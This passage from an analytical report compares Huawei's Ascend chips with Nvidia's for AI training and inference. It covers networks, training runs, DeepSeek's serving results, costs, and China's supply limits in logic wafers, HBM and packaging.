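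The system fills 16 racks. Twelve hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight Ascend 910C chips, and the other four hold only network switches. Each server has 112 links to those switches, which have exactly enough ports for all 5,376 links. The network is non-blocking, meaning that no two servers have to share a link and all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server and that the extra delay is under a millionth of a second.

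Nvidia's 72-chip rack is also non-blocking, with faster links and fewer chips. Huawei's next systems are much larger but lack this property. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for how fast each chip can send data.

| System | Chips | Link speed per chip, TB/s | Full speed between all chips | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | yes | shipping |
| Nvidia Blackwell rack | 72 | 0.9 | yes | shipping |
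| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 1.8 | yes | second half of 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | no | late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | no | late 2027 |

The Atlas 950's network is built in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full system. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested. A chip can put data into the network at 1 terabyte per second, but the data may not reach every other chip that fast.

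If the links between groups could carry only a quarter of what the chips can send, a training run that kept most of its traffic within each group would hardly slow down. But if every chip had to send data to another group at once, each would get only 0.25 terabytes per second. Engineers need to know the bisection bandwidth, which is how much data can flow between two halves of the system at the same time. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published this figure.

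On paper, Huawei's new chips have fast links relative to their arithmetic speed. An Ascend 950DT does about 1,000 8-bit operations in the time it takes to send one byte, while a B300 does about 5,600. A company that replaced each B300 with 6.75 950DTs, enough to match its 4-bit speed, would need about 0.25 terabytes per second of bandwidth from each Huawei chip if the work were divided ideally, and 0.9 in the worst case. The 950DT's links are fast enough for both, as long as congestion in the shared parts of the network does not slow the data down.

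Performance therefore depends heavily on where engineers place the work. They could keep tensor parallelism within a rack and split the pipeline between groups, since pipeline stages exchange little data. But the best arrangement varies with the AI model, and Huawei's software has to find it. General models of computer systems can't replace measurements here. *MLSYSIM* (2026), for example, separates the limits of a network's layout from the cost of each communication pattern, but it represents each layout by a constant, so it misses congestion that varies during a run.

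Nvidia has the same problem outside its racks, where each chip's bandwidth falls ninefold, so it relies on software to keep heavy traffic inside them. Because each Nvidia chip does more of the computation, a group of 72 can handle a larger part of the training job, and Nvidia has less reason to build a network for thousands of chips.

A larger network also needs more equipment. The full Atlas 950 fills about 160 cabinets and covers nearly 1,000 square metres, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*. At 64 chips per cabinet, only 128 of those cabinets would hold AI chips. The system can do about as much 4-bit arithmetic as 17 racks of B300s. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip racks, and that the many switches and optical parts in a larger system use more power and fail more often.

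Yicai Global reported that the version Huawei was due to show at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, so it was one of the eight groups in the full design. Running it successfully would show little about the links between groups, where congestion is most likely.

### Training runs on Ascend chips

The best-documented large run on Huawei's chips is Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights, of which each token uses 39 billion. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) reports training it on about 6,000 Ascend chips at a utilisation of 30.0%, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup with about 4,000 chips. Total throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second, and throughput per chip rose by about 60%.

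The team first adapted the model to the hardware, using a simulator to compare around 10,000 possible designs. It chose one with unusually wide layers because the Ascends were fast at arithmetic relative to their memory bandwidth and links. Wider layers give a chip more arithmetic to do with each number it receives. The simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2 in the real run.

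The engineers then used all four kinds of parallelism. They split each layer's tables across eight chips, divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages, and spread the experts across four groups of chips. One copy of the model therefore occupied 512 chips, and the cluster held about 12 copies. The team reports that idle time in the pipeline fell from 18.98% to 10.49% when each chip took two blocks of layers. Both figures match the formula for 64 pieces.

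The team also reduced traffic between servers. Each token used eight experts, and the ordinary method could send it across the slow links once per expert. The team instead sent each token once to each of the other three server groups, then used the fast links inside each server to distribute it to the right experts. By the team's formulas, this cut traffic between servers from eight units per token to three. The chips also did arithmetic while the remaining data was in transit.

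This is good evidence that software can recover much of the performance lost to a weak network. But the run was small by frontier standards. The team designed the model for the Ascend 910B, which is about a third as fast as an H100, so 6,000 of them have the arithmetic speed of about 2,000 H100s. At 1.46 million tokens per second, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 79 days and use about 2.3×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the compute used for the largest run at the end of 2024.

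Huawei says the finished model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025. If so, a modest cluster of Ascend chips could produce a model close to the best Chinese models of the time. The result doesn't show that utilisation would stay at 30% on a cluster ten or a hundred times as large.

Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascend chips, which is compatible with Pangu's success. The Pangu engineers worked for the chips' designer and could design their model to suit the chips. An outside developer usually starts with a model and software designed for Nvidia's hardware.

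Chinese companies assembled much larger systems in 2026. At the Shanghai conference in July, the computer maker Sugon presented the Dawning 8000, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls China's first domestically produced cluster with 100,000 AI cards. If the cards were as fast as Huawei's 910B, the cluster would have the computing power of about 33,000 H100s, more than 16 times that of the cluster that trained Pangu. A long training run on it would be a much stronger test of whether many weaker chips can train a frontier model, if its operators published the utilisation and the number of interruptions.

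Huawei has promised more for its newer systems than it has demonstrated. It says that the Atlas 950 "significantly boosts model training efficiency" compared with conventional clusters, but the 2.75-fold gain in utilisation that Wang Tao presented in September 2026 came from a simulation. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's engineering could credibly narrow the gap with Nvidia, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume that it closes the gap.

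### What the substitution would cost

A cluster of 100,000 B300s would cost about $4 billion for the chips alone, at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each. A B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at 4-bit precision, so a Chinese company would need 675,000 950DTs to match that cluster, before any losses in the network. That is about twice as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

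Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed $20,000. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). The quotes had risen by 20 to 50% in two months, depending on the contract.

| What the 950DTs have to match | Chips needed | Cost at $20,000 | Cost at $37,255 |
|---|---|---|---|
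| 4-bit arithmetic | 675,000 | $13.5 billion | $25.1 billion |
| 8-bit arithmetic | about 500,000 | $10 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Memory bandwidth | 200,000 | $4 billion | $7.5 billion |

At the assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's chips would cost 3.4 times as much as Nvidia's for the same 4-bit arithmetic and the same amount for equal memory bandwidth. At the higher, reported price, they would cost 6.3 times as much for arithmetic and nearly twice as much for bandwidth. The arithmetic rows are usually the better guide for training.

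Lower utilisation would raise the cost further. If the B300s reached 40% utilisation and the Ascends 30%, as in the Pangu run, the company would need 900,000 Ascends to do the same 4-bit work, at a cost of about $34 billion. It would also have to pay for a network with nine times as many connections.

Huawei's 950PR, which has the same logic dies as the 950DT but slower memory, might reduce the cost. It sold for a little over 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) in September, so 675,000 of them would cost about $8 billion. The chip has as much memory bandwidth per unit of 8-bit compute as the B300, so its slower memory doesn't rule it out for training. Still, Reuters describes the 950DT as the version for developing models.

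Power is another large difference. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 kilowatts for Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. That is roughly 1.5 kilowatts per Huawei chip and 2 per Nvidia chip, including networking. If 950DT systems draw as much per chip as the CloudMatrix does, 675,000 chips would need about 1 gigawatt, around five times as much as 100,000 Blackwells.

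The Institute for Progress estimates that energy is about a tenth of the cost of a B300 cluster. Using five times as much energy at the same electricity price would therefore cost about half as much as the entire Nvidia cluster. Cheap Chinese power would reduce this expense, but the chips would still cost more than the energy.

A government or a very large company could still afford even $25 billion, which is less than two years of the maximum rent Anthropic agreed to pay for xAI's data centres. The price rise is more worrying for Huawei's customers because Reuters attributes it to a worldwide shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy on the grey market for several times what foreign buyers pay.

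The shortage has raised the prices of other Chinese chips too. The price of the older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, and Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30% in two months. While memory is scarce, buying more chips to make up for their weakness is likely to make further chips more expensive.

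## Whether weaker chips can run models for many users

Weaker chips can replace stronger ones more easily in inference than in training. All the chips in a training run work on one job, while an operator serving users can divide chips into many separate groups. Each group runs its own copy of the model, and the groups don't need fast links between them. A group can also be small. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide from the open-source serving project vLLM, explains how to run the model of that name on one server with eight Ascend chips. A country can therefore serve more users by adding groups, without the losses that build up in a very large cluster.

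Each group of chips still has to hold a full copy of the model and the stored context of every conversation it is handling, and repeatedly read both from memory. A weak chip's usefulness for inference therefore depends mostly on the capacity and speed of its memory.

### One request, step by step

For example, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 40 billion one-byte weights takes up 40 GB of memory. A user sends it a prompt of 10,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000 tokens.

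In prefill, the chip does about two operations per weight for each token, or 80 billion operations per token. A 10,000-token prompt therefore takes 8×10¹⁴ operations, which is 0.8 seconds for a chip that does 1 petaFLOP/s. Reading the weights once takes 0.01 seconds at 4 terabytes per second and 0.025 seconds at 1.6, so slower memory adds little time to prefill.

In decode, the chip reads all 40 GB for every token. At 4 terabytes per second, it can do this 4,000 ÷ 40 = 100 times a second, so a 1,000-token answer takes 10 seconds. At 8 terabytes per second, it can generate 200 tokens a second and the answer takes 5 seconds. At 1.6 terabytes per second, it can generate 40 tokens a second and the answer takes 25 seconds. These times are the same however fast the chip's logic is.

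Serving many users in one batch uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. At 1 petaFLOP/s, the chip can do the arithmetic for 12,500 tokens a second. If it runs 100 steps a second and each step produces one token per request, it would need 12,500 ÷ 100 = 125 simultaneous requests to use all of that capacity. With fewer than 125 requests, faster arithmetic would not speed up the answers.

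| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic, petaFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Steps per second | Requests at which arithmetic becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 1.6 | 40 | about 310 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 4.0 | 100 | 125 |
| H20 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 100 | 37 |
| H100 | 1.98 | 3.35 | 84 | about 295 |
| B300 | about 5 | 8.0 | 200 | about 310 |

Real chips are slower than this because each step also includes fixed delays, such as the time it takes to start a calculation. These delays hurt fast chips more. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured small models answering one request at a time. The H100 used only 27% of its memory bandwidth, while the L4, a much weaker Nvidia chip, used 81%. The H100 therefore achieved less than four times the L4's bandwidth, although its rated bandwidth is 11 times as high. *RPU* (2026) found that H100s sharing a model used a similar proportion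 of their bandwidth, 32%.

Software can recover some of this loss. TileRT, a program that runs the whole decode step as one continuous task, generated up to 500 tokens per second per user on a single B200 server. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, that is about three times as fast as a GB300 rack with ordinary software.

### What stored context and experts change

Engineers call each conversation's stored context the KV cache. For DeepSeek's R1, the cache takes about 1 GB per user at 32,000 tokens, according to *BOOST* (2026). R1's design makes the cache unusually compact.

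Suppose the model takes up 40 GB of memory and each request adds 1 GB. A chip with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth can generate at most 4,000 tokens per second across all requests, because it must read a request's 1 GB for each token. Memory size also limits how many requests the chip can hold at once. The next table shows each chip with its memory full, counting only the time spent reading from memory.

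| Chip | Memory, GB | Requests that fit | Steps per second | Tokens per second, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 | 88 | 12.5 | 1,100 |
| H100 | 80 | 40 | 42 | 1,700 |
| H20 | 96 | 56 | 42 | 2,300 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 | 104 | 28 | 2,900 |
| H200 | 141 | 101 | 34 | 3,400 |

The H200 generates twice as many tokens as the H100, although they have the same logic die. The 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed but also easily outperforms it. Huawei also sells a 96 GB version of the 950DT, which would only match the H20.

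R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, so for a single user the chips read about as much as they would for the 40-billion-weight model. But different tokens use different experts, 8 of the 256 in each layer. If each token's experts were picked at random, 100 users' tokens would together use about 96% of the experts in each layer, so the chips would read nearly the whole model at every step, and each expert would process only about three tokens.

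Operators therefore spread the experts over many chips and serve thousands of requests together. DeepSeek used groups of 144 H800s for decode, and Zuo and colleagues used 160 Ascend 910Cs, with one expert on each logic die. The network matters again in these groups, but they are hundreds of times smaller than a frontier training cluster. The messages between experts are also very short, so Epoch AI thinks the limited speed of Huawei's links may matter less for this work.

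### Why the H20 does well

The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the 2023 export limits, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory and higher bandwidth. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that arithmetic speed limits the H20 once a task needs more than 74 operations per byte it reads, compared with about 590 for the H100. Decode with ordinary numbers of users stays below 74, so the H20's slower arithmetic has little effect on it. Prefill needs far more than 74 operations per byte, so it is limited by the H20's arithmetic speed.

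Before the H20 went into mass production, SemiAnalysis wrote that it would be more than 20% faster than the H100 at inference. IFP and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* later gave similar figures in arguing for stricter controls. The H20's bandwidth is 19% higher than the H100's, so the original figure may have been a calculation of decode speed. In a test described by the developer site BestHub, the H20 was on average 1.1 times as fast as the H100 with an old model of 13 billion weights. It was slower in prefill and faster in decode, as expected, but a test of a single chip running a small model is weak evidence of how the H20 would perform in a large service.

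Which chip is better overall depends on how much of each prompt is new. With the 40-billion-weight model, processing 10,000 new prompt tokens would take 2.7 seconds of an H20's time and 0.4 seconds of an H100's. Writing 1,000 tokens, at the full-memory rates above, would take 0.43 seconds of an H20's time and 0.60 seconds of an H100's. In total, the request would use about three times as much chip time on the H20.

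But a chatbot or agent often receives the same text again with a little added at the end. If the operator has stored the earlier context and only 3% of the prompt is new, prefill falls to 0.08 seconds on the H20 and 0.01 seconds on the H100. The H20 then takes 0.51 seconds in total and the H100 takes 0.61, so an H20 is equivalent to about 1.2 H100s, compared with a third of an H100 when the whole prompt has to be processed.

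### Why Huawei made two versions of one chip

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. The two chips have the same logic but different memory. In the example above, they process prompts equally fast, but the 950DT generates more than twice as many tokens.

The split also saves scarce HBM. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably more like LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type that Chinese factories already make in quantity.

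Buyers may not get the full specifications. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found many variants of both chips, with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory. Only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's targets, so the company sells the rest in weaker versions, pairing weak memory with weak logic.

### Huawei's 2025 chip against Nvidia's Hopper chips

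Zuo and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, tested R1 on the company's 384-chip system in 2025. The 910C cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, but it can multiply 8-bit whole numbers. Based on the paper's figures, it does so at about 1,500 trillion operations per second. The team converted the model to that format and found that it had almost the same accuracy as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

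The Nvidia figures in the table come from results already published by DeepSeek and the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, rather than from a side-by-side test of the systems.

| Tokens per second per chip | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's test | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang's test | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |

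The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both stages. The H800's prefill figures differ by almost a factor of two, probably because DeepSeek's own test had a nearly ideal balance of work between experts, while its live service handled real traffic.

Huawei emphasises that its 910C generated more tokens per unit of arithmetic speed than Nvidia's H100. This is a poor measure for decode, where memory bandwidth matters more. For each terabyte per second of bandwidth, the 910C generated about 610 tokens a second and the H100 about 650, so Huawei's software was only slightly less efficient.

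The results also depend on how fast each answer has to appear. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, each 910C could handle 96 requests at once and write 1,943 tokens per second. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it could handle only eight requests at once and write 538 tokens per second. A company that sells answers at the faster speed therefore needs about 3.6 times as many chips to produce the same number of tokens.

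### DeepSeek's service on the Ascend 950

The best evidence on Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, comes from DeepSeek, which by December 2026 was using it to serve its V4.1 Flash model to large numbers of users. DeepSeek published figures for two hours of live traffic on 1 December. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens per second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A rival system took 205 milliseconds to start answering, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026).

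DeepSeek didn't name the rival chip. In *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, 赵 (2026) infers from the hardware DeepSeek's software supports that it was Nvidia's B200 or GB200. At 80% load and off-peak prices, each Ascend earned 117.9 yuan an hour, 37% of the 318.1 yuan each rival chip earned.

DeepSeek also tested the 950DT and the B200 in identical set-ups, with the model's experts spread over 64 chips and contexts of about 130,000 tokens. In *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, a contributor read the results off DeepSeek's charts. In prefill, the 950DT reached about 37% of the B200's speed. In decode, its relative speed fell from 93% with eight users per chip to 36% with 256.

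The 93% is misleading because the B200 is mostly idle with eight users. It could serve many more users before its answers became as slow as the Ascend's. The last column shows an estimate of how many, interpolated between the B200 results.

| Users per chip | 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | 950DT's share | Users a B200 could serve at the 950DT's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | about 25 |
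| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | about 50 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | about 100 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | about 200 |

At equal answer speed, a B200 could serve about three times as many users as a 950DT in every row. This ratio agrees with the difference in revenue and lies between the B200's twofold lead in bandwidth and its lead in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 5.6-fold according to the article.

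DeepSeek can run a business despite a threefold gap. Huawei was quoting prices of more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT in September. A chip earning 117.9 yuan an hour without interruption would bring in that much in about three months, before the cost of servers, power and staff. A B200 would still earn far more for a similar outlay. DeepSeek measured all these figures itself, but it had little reason to favor either chip, since it uses both.

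Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed", while Epoch AI says it is years behind Nvidia's. For inference, DeepSeek's results support Shan and Patel's view, at least for a company with engineers who can write their own low-level code. 赵 reports that after an update in November, the attention calculations in prefill used 98.5% of the Ascend's available arithmetic capacity.

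Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports an even better result. The Chinese developer MiniMax says M4 generates 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT, as many as rival models do on Nvidia's GB300. But MiniMax compared different models, so its figure reflects M4 as much as the chip. M4 stores context on solid-state drives, which are much cheaper than HBM. This suggests developers can design models to need less HBM, which China lacks.

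### Long answers, agents and reinforcement learning

Models trained to reason at length before answering need more decode per question. Lennart Heim told ChinaTalk that a model that used to answer in one second might now take ten, during which other users cannot use the chips. He also said that restricting HBM probably affects the use of models more than their training.

Agents, by contrast, resend their growing record of work to the model at every turn, so their prompts become very long but contain little new text. In DeepSeek's live service on Ascend chips, 97.2% of the input came from stored context, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). An average prompt of 98,000 tokens therefore contained only about 2,800 new ones. At the prefill speed in DeepSeek's tests, about 30,000 tokens per second, a 950DT would process the new tokens in a tenth of a second, while the full prompt would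 take more than three seconds.

According to a headline in 第一财经's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), DeepSeek's agent program had 1.54 million daily users and used 92 trillion tokens a day in November, or about 60 million tokens per user each day. No service could practically reprocess that much text from the beginning with each request. SemiAnalysis therefore tests chips on recorded sessions of coding agents, where results depend on the space for stored context and the speed of moving it, as well as the chip's speed.

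An operator that reuses stored context for most of its input needs less prefill, so it gains less from fast arithmetic and more from memory. That favours the H20 and the 950DT over the 950PR, which is best at prefill and makes up half of Huawei's expected output in 2026.

Spare arithmetic capacity is still somewhat useful during decode. Many services have the model guess a few tokens ahead, then check the guesses together while reading the weights only once. In its tests, Huawei assumed that 70% of the guesses would be right and found that the method sped up text generation by 6% to 49%, with the largest gains when few users shared a chip.

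The network matters too. By Nexithon Technologies' figures, a GB300 is equivalent to about 25 H100s for agents, but DeepSeek found a B200 equivalent to only about three 950DTs, whose bandwidth is close to the H100's. The two tests are hard to compare because they used different models and software. But part of the difference is probably due to the 950DT's 4-bit arithmetic and its fast network joining far more than eight chips, both of which the H100 lacks.

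Reinforcement learning makes decode part of training. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and separate groups of weaker chips can do it while a tightly linked cluster updates the weights. Weak chips with good memory can therefore help to build a frontier model even if they could not train one alone. Heim expects the distinction between training and deployment to become "increasingly fuzzy".

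Weaker chips can also free better chips for training. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government-linked institute, told Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) that if more services moved to domestic chips, companies could use their most advanced chips to develop new models. A rule that allows exports of chips good only for inference would then indirectly add to a country's training capacity.

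How much Chinese companies gain from this depends on how many chips they can get. The South China Morning Post reported that when DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, it warned that capacity would be limited until the second half of the year, when it expected Huawei's Ascend 950. In October, Shan and Patel wrote that DeepSeek still could not buy the compute it needed. If three 950DTs do the work of one B200, the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 can serve as many users as about 107,000 B200s. That is less than 2% of the number of chips Epoch AI expects from Nvidia that year.

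## What limits China's output of AI chips

An AI chip needs logic dies, memory and a package that joins them, so a company can make only as many chips as its scarcest component allows. For Huawei in 2026, that component is probably high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese factories can make more logic dies than they have HBM for, although the dies are weak and many don't work.

### Logic wafers

Huawei designs its Ascend chips but relies on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to produce the logic dies. The leading Chinese foundry is SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation). Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several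 steps, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to remain roughly twice SMIC's through 2030.

SMIC's weakness mattered less while Huawei still had Taiwanese dies. In 2024, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), counts more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei from TSMC in violation of export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. The study forecast that the stock would run out by about June 2026.

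It also expected that SMIC could replace those dies. It conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls the foundry's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices. The number of AI chips each wafer can supply depends mostly on yield.

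### Die size and yield

If defects fall at random and equally densely over a wafer, the share of dies without any defect is

**yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)**

Epoch AI uses the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip and assumes that 70% of the dies work, which implies about one defect for every 384 mm². At the same defect density, the yield would be 35% for a 400 mm² die, the size in the Ascend 950, and 18% for a 665 mm² die, the size in the 910C.

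The table applies these yields to a standard wafer 300 millimetres across, allowing for incomplete dies at the edge.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies on a wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | about 6 | about 13 |

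With the smaller dies, Huawei gets 3.6 times as many chips from each wafer and about 2.2 times as much compute, although each chip is weaker. Without defects, the two designs would give nearly the same compute per wafer, at 32 and 36 H100-equivalents. This advantage therefore comes almost entirely from yield, and it will shrink as SMIC's process improves.

The real defect density is unknown, and the 70% is an assumption. Huawei can also sell dies in which some cores are faulty, so it loses fewer than the formula suggests. Still, the arithmetic could plausibly explain why Huawei's 2026 chip has lower total processing performance than its 2025 chip. McGuire sees this drop as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or even all of the earlier Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues disagree, having expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost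 half a million of the older 910Bs.

Smaller dies help only when good logic is scarce, because every package needs memory even if its logic is weak. The 910C has about 0.63 H100-equivalents per 100 GB of memory, compared with 0.52 for the 96 GB version of the 950DT and 0.35 for the 144 GB version. Huawei is short of HBM, which favors pairing it with large, strong dies, but it is also short of working dies, which favors making them small.

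Logic appears to be the lesser problem, based on a rough calculation from the same figures. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At a 35% yield, and with a fifth of the packages failing, these chips would take about 4,400 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. If SMIC also had to make the logic for the 430,000 910Cs in the estimate, the total would still be less than a fifth of that capacity. Logic would become the main limit only if yields were far below 35% or other customers took nearly all the wafers.

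SMIC can get about 320 working phone chips of 137 square millimetres from one wafer, or the logic for seven 910C AI chips. Patel and colleagues note that small phone processors therefore make better business sense for SMIC while its yields are poor. They add that Huawei could make fewer phone chips if it wanted more AI chips, since rivals such as Xiaomi can still order theirs from TSMC.

### HBM from Chinese factories

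HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory (DRAM) because manufacturers have to stack eight or more DRAM dies and connect them vertically. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the HBM market. China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 but was only beginning to make HBM, as was a smaller company, XMC.

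The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had started making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200. The article called this a milestone that could ease a key constraint on Chinese AI chips.

Later reports were less hopeful. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people familiar with the plans, who said only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable. The figure for SK Hynix was around 70%. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months and had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, and it was likely to cost more than foreign HBM3E. CXMT was going ahead anyway because Chinese designers could not get enough memory elsewhere.

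Stacking is one reason why HBM yields are so sensitive. Suppose that each layer of an eight-layer stack has the same chance of success and that one bad layer ruins the stack. CXMT's yield of 25% then means that each layer succeeds 84% of the time, since 0.84⁸ ≈ 0.25. SK Hynix's yield of 70% requires 96%. If CXMT made that modest improvement in each layer, it would get nearly three times as much HBM from the same wafers. At its current success rate per layer, a twelve-layer stack would yield only about 12%. This may be why Epoch AI expects Huawei's 950DTs to use the shorter stacks in 2026, which give each chip 96 gigabytes instead of 144.

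It is unclear how much Chinese HBM Huawei already uses. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume at the end of November 2026. Yet Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying where it came from. Epoch AI had estimated that CXMT and XMC would supply enough HBM for 240,000 chips that year, or almost a million stacks. Either the two companies make more than outsiders can see, or that estimate is too high, in which case more of the memory in Huawei's newest chips may be foreign.

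There are good reasons to expect Chinese production to grow quickly. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT has hired engineers from all three leading companies and stockpiled years' worth of equipment. It could still buy leading Japanese tools for making the vertical connections, and Chinese packaging companies were learning to do the stacking. CXMT expected to process 300,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2025. According to the study, China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of that capacity. Ten million would be enough for 2.5 million 950DTs, before losses in packaging. But CXMT first has to convert its production lines, and Patel and colleagues forecast only about 2 million stacks for 2026.

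Huawei can also avoid HBM by using memory similar to LPDDR, as it probably did in the 950PR. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on a new generation of DRAM and two larger LPDDR chips. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips like the 950PR, though a severe HBM shortage could change those plans.

### The foreign stockpile and smuggling

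Most of the HBM in Huawei's chips so far has come from abroad. Chinese companies had months of warning before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, and they bought about 13 million stacks in time. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. A 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

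Epoch AI estimates what was left for 2026 as follows:

- It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks.
- By the end of 2025, Huawei had used about 6.1 million in finished chips. Since a fifth of packages fail, it had consumed about 7.6 million in all.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would supply 280,000 910Cs, after the same losses.
- Memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, which brings the total to 430,000.

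This memory will run out in 2026. It is also too old for the 950DT, which needs HBM3 or better, so Huawei can use it only in 910Cs.

Smuggling is harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues say that two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied China with HBM attached to chips that did not work. The 2024 rule did not cover packaged HBM. By September 2025, they believed this trade had stopped, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal, but they warned that there could be other sources. Epoch AI, which calls the smuggling an allegation, assumes that the unusual part of the two companies' revenue came from smuggled memory sold at $15 per gigabyte. That would be enough memory for 80,000 chips in 2026.

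To test how much smuggling could matter, Epoch AI supposes that in 2028 Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it. The scenario is implausible because the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion. It would raise Huawei's output from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, which is still only 11% of Nvidia's.

### Packaging

In the last stage, Huawei's partners mount the logic dies and memory on an interposer, and a mistake here can waste working components. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages succeed. If 90% did, Huawei would get 12.5% more chips from the same memory.

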